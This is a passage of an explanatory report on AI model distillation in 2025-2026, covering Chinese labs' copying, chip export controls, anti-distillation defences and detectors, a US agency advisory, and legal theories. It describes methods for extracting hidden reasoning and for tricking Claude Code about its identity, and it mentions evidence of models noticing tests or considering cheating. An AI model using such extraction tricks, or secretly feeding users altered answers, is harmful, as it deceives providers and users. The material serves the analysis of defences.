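The opposite view is that fear of theft makes developers more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the essays he wrote after OpenAI dismissed him, that an American lead would be worth little if China could simply steal the results, so anyone who wants to win should lock down the laboratories. The argument is strongest for a developer that has a long lead and expects a thief to succeed. It also appeals to governments, which care more about their country's position than about which company is ahead.

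Events in 2026 support this view for defences against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently strengthened theirs once they believed that Chinese companies were gaining from distillation. These defences mostly inconvenience customers rather than the developer's own researchers. There is less evidence that competition has pushed companies towards the upper RAND levels, where the measures slow research directly. The clearest effort in that direction, the SL5 Task Force's draft, is designed to postpone most of this disruption.

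### How much of China's progress copying explains

American officials often treat K3 and its predecessors as products of copying. SCSP, though it wants stronger action against copying, recognises that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains. It warns that "convergence does not establish causation", since test scores cannot show how much of a model's performance comes from the company's own work and how much from copying.

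By SCSP's approximate readings, American models led by 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025, before K3 cut the lead to five. Most of the narrowing happened before the campaigns that Anthropic described, although OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying during 2024. The lead then grew during 2025. If copying were the main cause of the narrowing, the lead should have followed the growth in copying more closely, though it also changes depending on which company has just released a model.

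Some of K3's strengths cannot have come from another model's answers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes its efficiency to three changes in design, two of which Moonshot had published as papers with code:

- K3 uses a form of linear attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones. In the usual form, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work, while in the linear form it only doubles.
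- Moonshot redesigned the residual connections, which carry information past each layer of the network to later ones.
- The model is sparser, meaning that it uses a smaller share of its weights for each word.

A competitor who collects Claude's answers learns nothing about how Anthropic arranges the components inside the model. The best public attack on a commercial language model recovered one layer and revealed little about the rest.

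K3's success in front-end programming is also evidence that Moonshot added something of its own, because a model trained only to imitate others would not normally beat all of them. But the Arena result is based on developers' preferences, which style can influence, as the Berkeley experiments of 2023 showed.

Epoch AI offers another explanation that does not involve distillation. Once a leader shows that something is possible, others try to reproduce it from public information. A small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI doubts that such imitation can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because the leaders can borrow the followers' ideas too.

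Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies so short of chips might keep up. Based on patchy evidence, it guesses that learning from a stronger model could let a laboratory reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

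Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking because developers now get more of a model's final ability from reinforcement learning and less from a teacher's answers. He expects distillation to remain useful when a company enters a new subject where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. He notes that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. If so, blocking access to the most powerful model might not deprive a competitor of its best teacher.

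### Chip controls and the delays of November 2026

By November 2026, Chinese developers had less access to both chips and the models they distill from, which provides the closest thing to a test of how much they gain by copying. The evidence comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times that relies on anonymous sources. Zhipu, or Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One source said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame for the delay. Z.ai then hoped to release the model by the end of the year.

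The second obstacle was a US rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been using American chips without importing them by renting them in other countries. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship American chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

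A data centre at the limit of 750 chips provides about 550,000 chip hours a month, which is not much for a frontier developer. DeepSeek's main training run for V3, a 2024 model, took 2,664,000 chip hours on chips about as fast as the H100, so one such data centre would have needed almost five months. K3 is four times the size of V3, though its designers also made it more efficient.

Moonshot is especially exposed to losing foreign computing power. According to Cornelißen, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in K3's development. Reuters' sources said that losing all its foreign capacity could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more, which would push Kimi K4 to about mid-2027. The company was trying to rent more capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chip makers, according to Constantin, while Z.ai had partly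 switched on a data centre with Chinese chips. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

These accounts are some of the best evidence that copying helps. The sources had little reason to invent a dependence on distillation, because admitting it is embarrassing for a Chinese company, especially when its government denies the practice. Still, an employee may prefer to blame American safeguards for a late model when the real cause is a failed experiment.

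They also suggest that copying matters less than chips. Before the new rule, Z.ai was delayed by a month or two at most, and safeguards explained only part of that. Losing foreign chips could delay Moonshot by six months or more. The comparison is rough, because the estimate for Moonshot is a forecast that assumes it loses all access to foreign chips, while developers who lost some of their American teacher models could still find others.

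No one can neatly divide a delay between the loss of chips and the loss of models to copy, because the two effects multiply. If copying triples what a company can achieve with its computing power, 100 units of its own are worth 300. Losing half its chips would leave it with the equivalent of 150, and losing the models it copies from would leave it with 100. Losing both would leave it with 50, a sixth of what it started with. The separate losses of 150 and 200 add up to 350, which is more than the 300 it had to begin with.

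Just Security argues that distillation undermines export controls, because the controls are meant to preserve an American advantage in computing power and copying lets Chinese companies get more from the chips they have. It cites an estimate that the United States had 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. But the controls also make copying more tempting, as the second row of the table above shows. A government that restricts only access to chips or only copying should expect companies to shift some of their effort to the other.

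A third option for Chinese companies is to make better use of the chips they have. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If that is true, it would be an example of chip shortages encouraging the kind of engineering that made V3 cheap to train.

### Copying between American developers

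The incentive to copy does not depend on nationality. On 30 April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit, Elon Musk admitted to OpenAI's lawyers that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent (Semafor, *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models*, 2026). A jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the verdict did not settle whether xAI had done anything wrong, because the case was not about copying.

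Musk's answer is better evidence than most of the accusations against Chinese companies, because he gave it under oath and against his own interest. It is also vague, since "to some extent" could mean a few experiments or an important part of a Grok model's training. The testimony contains no sign that xAI used false accounts. The follower's calculation fits xAI well in one respect, because the company started years after OpenAI with plenty of money and chips and mainly lacked time.

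Other American companies may have done the same without anyone noticing. Anthropic's disclosures name only Chinese firms, but an American firm can open an account under its own name and pay by invoice, so investigators would find no stolen cards or hidden servers. Its requests would look like those of any large customer.

American companies learn from Chinese models too. The commerce ministry said that many had distilled them. Fortune reports, for example, that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, released the day before K3. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, used Kimi to help build its own coding agent. Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5, so nobody needed false accounts to use it. But if K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs, some of what Anthropic accuses Moonshot of taking may have reached an American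 competitor through it.

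## Defences that make outputs less useful for training

Limits on outgoing data do little against distillation, so developers need other defences. They can try to sell answers that are useful to people but make poor training data, search their traffic for distillation attempts, or mark their text so that they can recognise a copy later. Researchers tested all of these defences in 2025 and 2026, and most worked well only against people who did not try to evade them.

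### Choosing words that harm a student

A language model usually has several acceptable words to choose from at each step. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed favouring the ones that would do the most damage to a student model trained on them.

The developer does not know which student a copyist will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. It picks a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at that skill fastest. It then makes a slightly damaged copy of the proxy by moving the weights a tiny step, ε, in that direction. For each possible next word *w*, it compares the two copies:

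$$\Delta(w)=\frac{\ln p_{\text{damaged}}(w)-\ln p_{\text{proxy}}(w)}{\varepsilon}$$

A high score means that the damage makes the word more probable. It is also very nearly true that training a student to give that word a higher probability pushes the student's weights towards the damage. Because of this symmetry, the developer can score every word in the vocabulary at once with two quick runs of a small model, instead of running a trial training step for each word.

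The teacher then chooses its next word with probability

$$P(w)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\ln p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(w)\right)$$

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally.

In the earlier tea example, the teacher chose "cup" 87 per cent of the time, "mug" 12 per cent and "shoe" 2 per cent. Suppose the harm scores are 0 for "cup", 2 for "mug" and 1 for "shoe". At ordinary temperature and λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 72, 26 and 2 per cent. At λ = 1, they become 49, 49 and 2 per cent. A reader would hardly notice "mug" appearing more often. Raising the temperature would also spoil the training data, but it would make "shoe" more common, which a reader would notice.

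Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, using a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. The student came from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher still solved 70 per cent of the problems, but training on its answers made the student worse. Raising the temperature instead did the same harm only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

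Even at 70 per cent, though, the teacher loses a lot of accuracy. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the student's accuracy falls by roughly 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent. The damage is also visible in the teacher's answers. In one published sample, the teacher was asked about a painter's income and began with stray words and a statement that it was not designed to help with sales calculations, then solved the problem correctly.

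### How these defences did in tests

Jiang tested simpler changes, which a developer can make after the model has written its answers. The nine versions included rewording the answers, cutting them short, removing the working, and replacing 5, 15 or 30 per cent of them with plausible wrong ones. Jiang compared each student's scores in mathematics, programming and conversation with those of a student trained on unaltered answers. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the score fell by no more than 7 per cent, and in some of these it rose slightly. The exception was the large fall in mathematics described earlier, which occurred when the working was removed.

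Replacing 30 per cent of the training answers with wrong ones did surprisingly little harm to the student model. Its programming score rose from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent, and its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten. A developer that used this defence on everyone would also give honest customers wrong answers 30 per cent of the time.

Jiang's test may understate some defences, because the student may not have improved in the first place, which would leave no gain for them to remove. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues used a larger teacher, with 72 billion weights, and tested three defences against three ways of copying. The table gives the students' average accuracy over six tests, in per cent.

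| Copying method | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | Teacher retrained to resist copying | Answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training directly on answers | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| Inventing follow-up questions | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Comparing the student's answers with the teacher's | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and in two of the nine cases the student model improved. A defence that hindered one copying method did almost nothing against another. Each student was trained on only 1,000 answers, far fewer than a large campaign would collect.

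Libon and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling works as well under different assumptions about the copyist, using the original models and 5,231 school mathematics problems. The original test assumed that the copyist asks each question once and trains on the answers as received. When Libon and colleagues tidied the collected text before training, which a copyist can do for free, the student did better than an untrained one at every strength of the defence they tried that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate. When they also allowed two requests per question, the three weakest settings lost almost all their effect. With enough requests and one extra input option, which some APIs offer and Anthropic has removed from recent Claude models, the student recovered almost completely at all of these strengths.

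Stricter limits on repeated requests would not solve this, because the defence gives honest customers a reason to repeat theirs. If a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, a customer who can recognise a right answer needs an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts. If the defence lowers accuracy to 70 per cent, the customer needs about 1.4. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test should allow the copyist at least as many attempts as an honest customer needs.

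Most tests also leave out reinforcement learning, which a frontier developer would normally do after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added that stage in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings almost matched one trained on answers produced without the defence, and did better than one that had skipped distillation. The harm lasted only at the strongest setting, which degraded the teacher so much that it was hardly worth copying.

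DeepSeek's training method for R1 suggests that a defence must leave a student model almost unable to solve problems before reinforcement learning stops working. In that method, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. If a defence halves the student's chance of success per attempt from 10 to 5 per cent, the share of questions with at least one successful attempt falls only from 81 to 56 per cent, so the student still has plenty to learn from.

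These experiments used only mathematics problems and student models with at most 3 billion weights, so they do not establish what would happen to a model the size of Kimi K3. But given these results, any claim that a defence "works" is hard to interpret without a description of the copyist. Libon and colleagues worry that a developer or regulator who relies on such a claim may stop looking for a better defence.

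### Recognising copying in the traffic

Because a single request rarely gives a copyist away, detection depends on patterns across many. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turned each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests get similar numbers. They then compared a window of 1,500 incoming requests, *X*, with an equally large sample of ordinary traffic, *Y*. If *s* is the average similarity between pairs of requests, the distance between the two groups is

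$$D^2=s(X,X)+s(Y,Y)-2\,s(X,Y)$$

When both groups are ordinary, the three averages are about equal and the distance is near zero. If copying requests instead have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other, ordinary requests have 0.3, and the average between the two kinds is 0.2, the distance is 0.6 + 0.3 − (2 × 0.2), or 0.5. The detector needs no examples of copying, because it raises an alarm when the distance is larger than nearly all the distances between samples of ordinary traffic.

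Mixing copying with ordinary requests weakens the signal faster than one might expect. If copying makes up a share ρ of the window, the distance becomes

$$D^2_{\text{mixed}}=\rho^2D^2$$

At a share of 10 per cent, only 1/100 of the signal remains, and at 5 per cent, 1/400. The detector's results, averaged over 14 sets of test traffic, follow this pattern.

| Share of copying in the window | Windows flagged |
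|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Six rival methods had false-alarm rates between 7 and 17 per cent. One of them did better at a share of 5 per cent, flagging 70.5 per cent of the windows, but it also flagged 14.2 per cent of honest windows.

Copying that makes up a small share of requests is easier to detect in a larger window. On five of the test sets, when copying made up 5 per cent of requests, the detector flagged 1.2 per cent of 100-request windows and 74.4 per cent of 1,500-request windows. But the accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, too few to fill one of the larger windows. A developer therefore has to combine accounts to see the pattern, and if it combines the wrong ones, it dilutes the copying with ordinary requests. Proxy services already cause this dilution by mixing the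 copying with requests from ordinary paying customers.

The detector is also less reliable when requests resemble ordinary ones. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, it flagged every batch from a method that generates follow-up questions, but none from a method that drew most of its questions from real users' conversations. Those batches held only 50 requests each, which probably explains part of the failure. Disguising the requests can also make the student model less accurate. When Liu, Guo and Dong selected questions that looked more ordinary, detection at a 5 per cent share fell from 84 to 70 per cent, and the student's accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent.

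Finding traffic that is known to be honest is a more awkward problem. When copying made up 5 per cent of the supposedly ordinary sample, the detector flagged 63 per cent of honest windows. A developer that has just discovered months of copying cannot be sure that its old records are free of it.

### How many honest customers a false alarm catches

A false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent sounds negligible, but honest customers vastly outnumber copyists. If a share π of accounts belongs to copyists, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of honest accounts, then the share of flagged accounts that really belong to copyists is

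$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 1,000 of them run by copyists, and checks one full window from each.

| Detector and traffic | Copyists flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Copyists among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% false alarms, undisguised copying | 1,000 | 2,997 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.3% false alarms, copying diluted to 5% | 590 | 2,997 | 1 in 6 |
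| 14.2% false alarms, copying diluted to 5% | 705 | 141,858 | 1 in 200 |

Even in the best case, the check flags three honest customers for every copyist. If the developer repeats it every month and the errors are independent, it will flag about 3.5 per cent of honest accounts, or 35,000, at least once in a year. In practice, it would flag many of the same honest customers repeatedly, because their regular use looks rather like copying. Examples include a university that runs thousands of test questions through a model and a company that tries many versions of one prompt.

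A second, independent kind of evidence helps a lot. If a check of payment details flags 80 per cent of copyists and 1 per cent of honest accounts, the first row shrinks to about 800 copyists and 30 honest customers. This is a good reason to combine several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic says it does when it attributes campaigns. A traffic detector is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but on these figures it would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically.

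### Hidden reasoning, identity checks and shared warnings

Showing customers a summary in place of the raw reasoning did best in Jiang's test, and it is also the defence that developers use most. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. When a program needs Claude to continue from earlier reasoning, it sends back what Anthropic calls a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's servers look up the full text without showing it to the customer.

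Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot recovered reasoning that the signatures should have protected. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 variations of a request to find out which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic said in September that it was introducing stronger protections.

Hiding the full reasoning trace may not be enough even if nobody manages to extract it, because a summary that shows customers how the model solved a problem can also help train a student model. Javaheri and colleagues compared students that learned from the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini with students that learned from material based only on the summaries and final answers. After reinforcement learning, both groups performed about equally well. The researchers shared their results with Google, OpenAI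 and Anthropic before publishing.

They were more positive about defences limited to one subject. Classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into categories, can block a narrow field such as hacking. Fable's classifiers frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy its hacking skills. Few honest customers need such answers, so the developer loses little business by refusing them. Blocking programming or mathematics, however, would remove much of what customers pay for.

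Identity checks are meant to keep copyists from becoming customers. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open thousands of accounts. These checks do not stop a copyist who uses API keys stolen from a verified company or buys transcripts from a reseller.

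Developers also warn each other, since someone banned by one for copying its model may already have accounts with another. According to *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026), US agencies recommended three immediate steps in September 2026: altering outputs, monitoring accounts for signs of copying, and sharing intelligence between providers.

### Watermarks and other evidence after the fact

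A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. It does not prevent copying, but it might help to prove it. In a common design, a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key counts the favoured words, *g*, in a text of *n* words and calculates how far the count exceeds chance:

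$$z=\frac{g-0.25n}{\sqrt{0.25\times0.75\times n}}$$

In a 200-word text, about 50 favoured words would appear by chance. A count of 80 gives a *z*-score of 4.9, and a score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million texts.

A student model trained on watermarked answers may also favour the watermark's words, but less strongly. If it uses them 26 per cent of the time instead of 25, an investigator needs about 30,000 words of its writing to reach a *z* of 4, which is easy to collect from a model on public sale. It is harder to know whether the preference survives training at all.

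Liu and colleagues' benchmark tested three kinds of watermark with three ways of copying a model, and most of the student models showed no clear trace of the watermark. The watermarks hardly affected how well the students performed, as expected of a method that is not meant to prevent copying.

Watermark tests can give false positives, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a watermark in court. For the copying method that invents follow-up questions, one test gave odds of about one in 40 million that the student's pattern was an accident. It gave almost the same odds for a student trained on answers without the watermark, so the first figure alone is not evidence that a student was trained on watermarked answers.

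Liu and colleagues also tested a method that needs no watermark. It puts the same 508 questions to a suspected copy and to the original, and counts how often their answers agree. A copy should agree with the original more often than a model that never learned from it. In 12 comparisons between a copy and another model, the copy agreed more often only twice. The comparison was hard because some of the other models came from the original's developer and probably had similar training. But a real investigation would face the same problem, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

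### What honest users lose

Most of these defences affect every customer, while a determined copyist can often get round them. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for all of a model's reasoning but show only a summary, so customers pay for text they cannot check. Identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to withhold them. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for the steps of a proof. A copyist might send the same request, and leaving out steps would make the answer less useful to both.

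Safety researchers read a model's raw reasoning to find out whether it recognised that it was being tested, or considered cheating, before it gave a harmless-looking answer. A summary may leave out this evidence. A developer can give selected outsiders the full text under contract, but the developer then decides who examines its model. Besides preventing copying, summaries can keep a model from revealing passwords and other secrets it memorised in training.

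Secretly altering answers is more troubling. The US agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", as quoted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The advice has some logic, because a copyist whose account is closed knows at once that the developer has noticed and moves to another account, while one who receives altered answers may keep paying for them and training on them for months.

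Altering answers to suspected accounts can harm honest users, because even in the best case in the table above, three of every four flagged accounts are honest. Someone who is refused service can complain or go elsewhere, but someone who receives a subtly wrong calculation has no reason to do either. The altered answers may also reach people other than the account holders. If Anthropic had altered Claude's replies to the requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded, the errors would have reached people who thought they were using Kimi.

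A developer does less harm by changing an output's style or reasoning than by changing its answer, although reasoning that looks sound but is not can also mislead. Libon and colleagues report a milder deception, revealed by leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. This would presumably contaminate a copyist's transcripts without changing the facts in an answer.

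The experiments offer little support for going further. Jiang's student model performed almost as well when 30 per cent of its training answers were wrong, even though the copyist in that test did not try to remove them. On this evidence, a developer that deliberately gave wrong answers would risk misleading honest customers for very little protection. Openly refusing a suspicious request, or asking the customer for identification, alerts a copyist, but it also lets an honest customer appeal against the decision.

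## The US advisory of September 2026 and whether distillation is theft

The official advice to alter the answers given to suspected copyists was part of a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. Most of the advisory is an accusation against six companies that the agencies said had run distillation campaigns against American models since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and StepFun, a start-up in Shanghai. Two days later, Anthropic published its own list of seven companies, which included Xiaomi, SenseTime and all of the agencies' six except StepFun. Because StepFun was not on Anthropic's list, the agencies probably had other sources as well.

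### What the agencies alleged

According to the agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over "millions" of exchanges. That count is less precise than Anthropic's figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone, but the agencies were more specific about which models each company copied and why. They allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to make its own Step 4 better at programming and at working as an agent. They also allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

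Anthropic had already described many of the methods in February. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists four that were missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One was buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among many developers, which is cheap because a subscription costs a flat fee. StepFun spread its sessions over a pool of employees' accounts in this way. The other three were central systems that send requests to several companies' models, software that removes identifying details, and automatic selection of the cheapest route.

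The agencies also claimed, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. But a company can put great effort into something that helps only moderately. The amount of text is also inconclusive. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3-Base, but more than twice the amount in the examples it later used to train R1. Just Security, which favours sanctions, wrote in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

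On the Chinese government's role, the agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that the government could be aware of the campaigns without directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that it did direct them. Two weeks later, China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot for leaking users' data to Anthropic. That would be odd if the state had planned the campaigns in detail, though officials could have known about the copying without knowing whose data went with it.

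The agencies recommended that developers watch for warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit. They also recommended altering the responses to suspected copyists. SecureWorld lists shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and changes of style as suitable alterations. These are milder than the wrong answers that Jiang tested. Developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but not suspected copyists.

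The third recommendation was that developers, cloud companies and resellers share what they see. Just Security explains that they had shared little because competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the rules was holding them back. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, asked for a similar statement on distillation. SecureWorld notes that the advisory did not say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection companies would have.

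### Models that came out too late

The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least nine of the 12 models came out after both releases.

But DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions. For each American model, the table shows how much later DeepSeek released its next version of V3 or R1.

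| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 | 6 days |
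| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 | 9 weeks |

(The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never sold under those names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.)

Later versions therefore explain most of the list, but not everything the agencies wrote about it. Claude Sonnet 4 probably came too late for R1, because six days is too short to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Grok 4, GPT-5 and the two newest Claude models certainly came too late, because DeepSeek released no R1 after May 2025 and built reasoning into the V3 line instead. The period the agencies gave is also wrong, because "mid-2025" might include August but not the end of September,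 when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agencies made similar slips elsewhere. They listed Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, although M2 came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. The list for Moonshot includes Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and also "Nano Banana", Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone train on its answers. The agencies may have compiled these lists from traffic records without checking every entry.

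The copying may still have happened despite these mistakes. After DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the developer Sam Paech reported that its word choices had come to resemble Gemini's. That would fit the agencies' list, although similar style is weak evidence. But the DeepSeek models that set off the stock market fall of January 2025 could have learned from only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one smaller model on the list. The agencies' objection to V3's $5.6 million cost rests on the same two or three models, since that figure is for the original version.

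The agencies also stated as fact that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had said much the same in July. The agencies gave no amount or dates, so they did not answer Lambert's argument that Fable came out too late to contribute much to K3's training.

### How four areas of law apply

Press reports used stronger language than the agencies. The agencies described "extraction" by six companies, while Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) accused China of trying to steal. Whether "steal" is fair depends on what a company did. It might have copied the weights file, bought a model's answers under a false name and trained on them, or trained on answers that other people had put on the web, as the Berkeley researchers did in 2023 with conversations from ShareGPT.

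None of these deprives the developer of its model, as theft normally would. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the case of a man who sold bootleg Elvis Presley records, the Supreme Court held that infringing copies were not stolen goods under a federal law on stolen property, partly because the copyright owner still had the copyright. But in 1996 Congress created a crime called theft of trade secrets, which includes copying them, and a jury convicted Linwei Ding of it although Google still had all its files.

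Breach of contract is the simplest claim against someone who buys answers under a false name. The developer must prove that the user agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. The terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid training competing models, so the first two points are easy to prove once the developer knows who the user was. The loss is harder to prove, because Anthropic would have to show how many customers left Claude for Kimi because Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers rather than because Kimi was cheap. Contract law normally compensates the victim without punishing the other side, and an American judgment would be hard to collect from a company in China.

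Copyright law can also override a contract. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collects posts from websites. He ruled in part that X could not use its terms to give itself something like a private copyright over posts that belonged to its users. A company accused of distilling a model could try the same argument, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the models' answers.

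A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it improperly, for instance through bribery or misrepresentation. Studying a product to work out how it operates is not improper in itself. A stolen weights file fits this law well, but a model's ordinary answers fit it badly, because a developer can hardly claim that something it sells to millions of people is secret. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether model outputs collected for distillation can be trade secrets.

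One precedent that might help a developer is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor had used a program to take millions of insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court said taking so many might amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. However, unlike those quotes, which were the contents of the database, Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights.

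The developer has a stronger case when copyists use tricks to get a model's hidden reasoning, which the developer deliberately withholds. A court might still have to decide what the copyists obtained. The Next Web describes prompts that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, and the model may produce a new explanation rather than the hidden text.

The main federal law on computer fraud forbids using a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access. According to Just Security, it may fit distillation better than trade-secret law does, because the copyists used false credentials to get past restrictions. But the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database,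 even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a genuine customer of a company's model who trains a rival model on its answers has probably broken a contract but not the computer-fraud law.

Using a stolen API key or returning after a ban is much more clearly unauthorised. In 2016, an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. The law is uncertain when a company pays in full under an invented name, since the developer let the account in, but only because it was deceived. Prosecutors could also consider ordinary fraud charges, which would be simplest where the copyist used stolen credit cards. But they would have trouble putting anyone on trial while the accused stayed in China.

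Copyright helps the developer least. The developer would have to own the copyright in the model's answers and show that the copyist reproduced protected expression rather than facts, methods or a general style. American copyright requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that a model wrote by itself has no copyright. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects the weights.

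| Area of law | Copying the weights file | Buying answers under a false name | Learning from published answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong against employees and others who signed | Strong, but the loss is hard to prove | Usually no contract |
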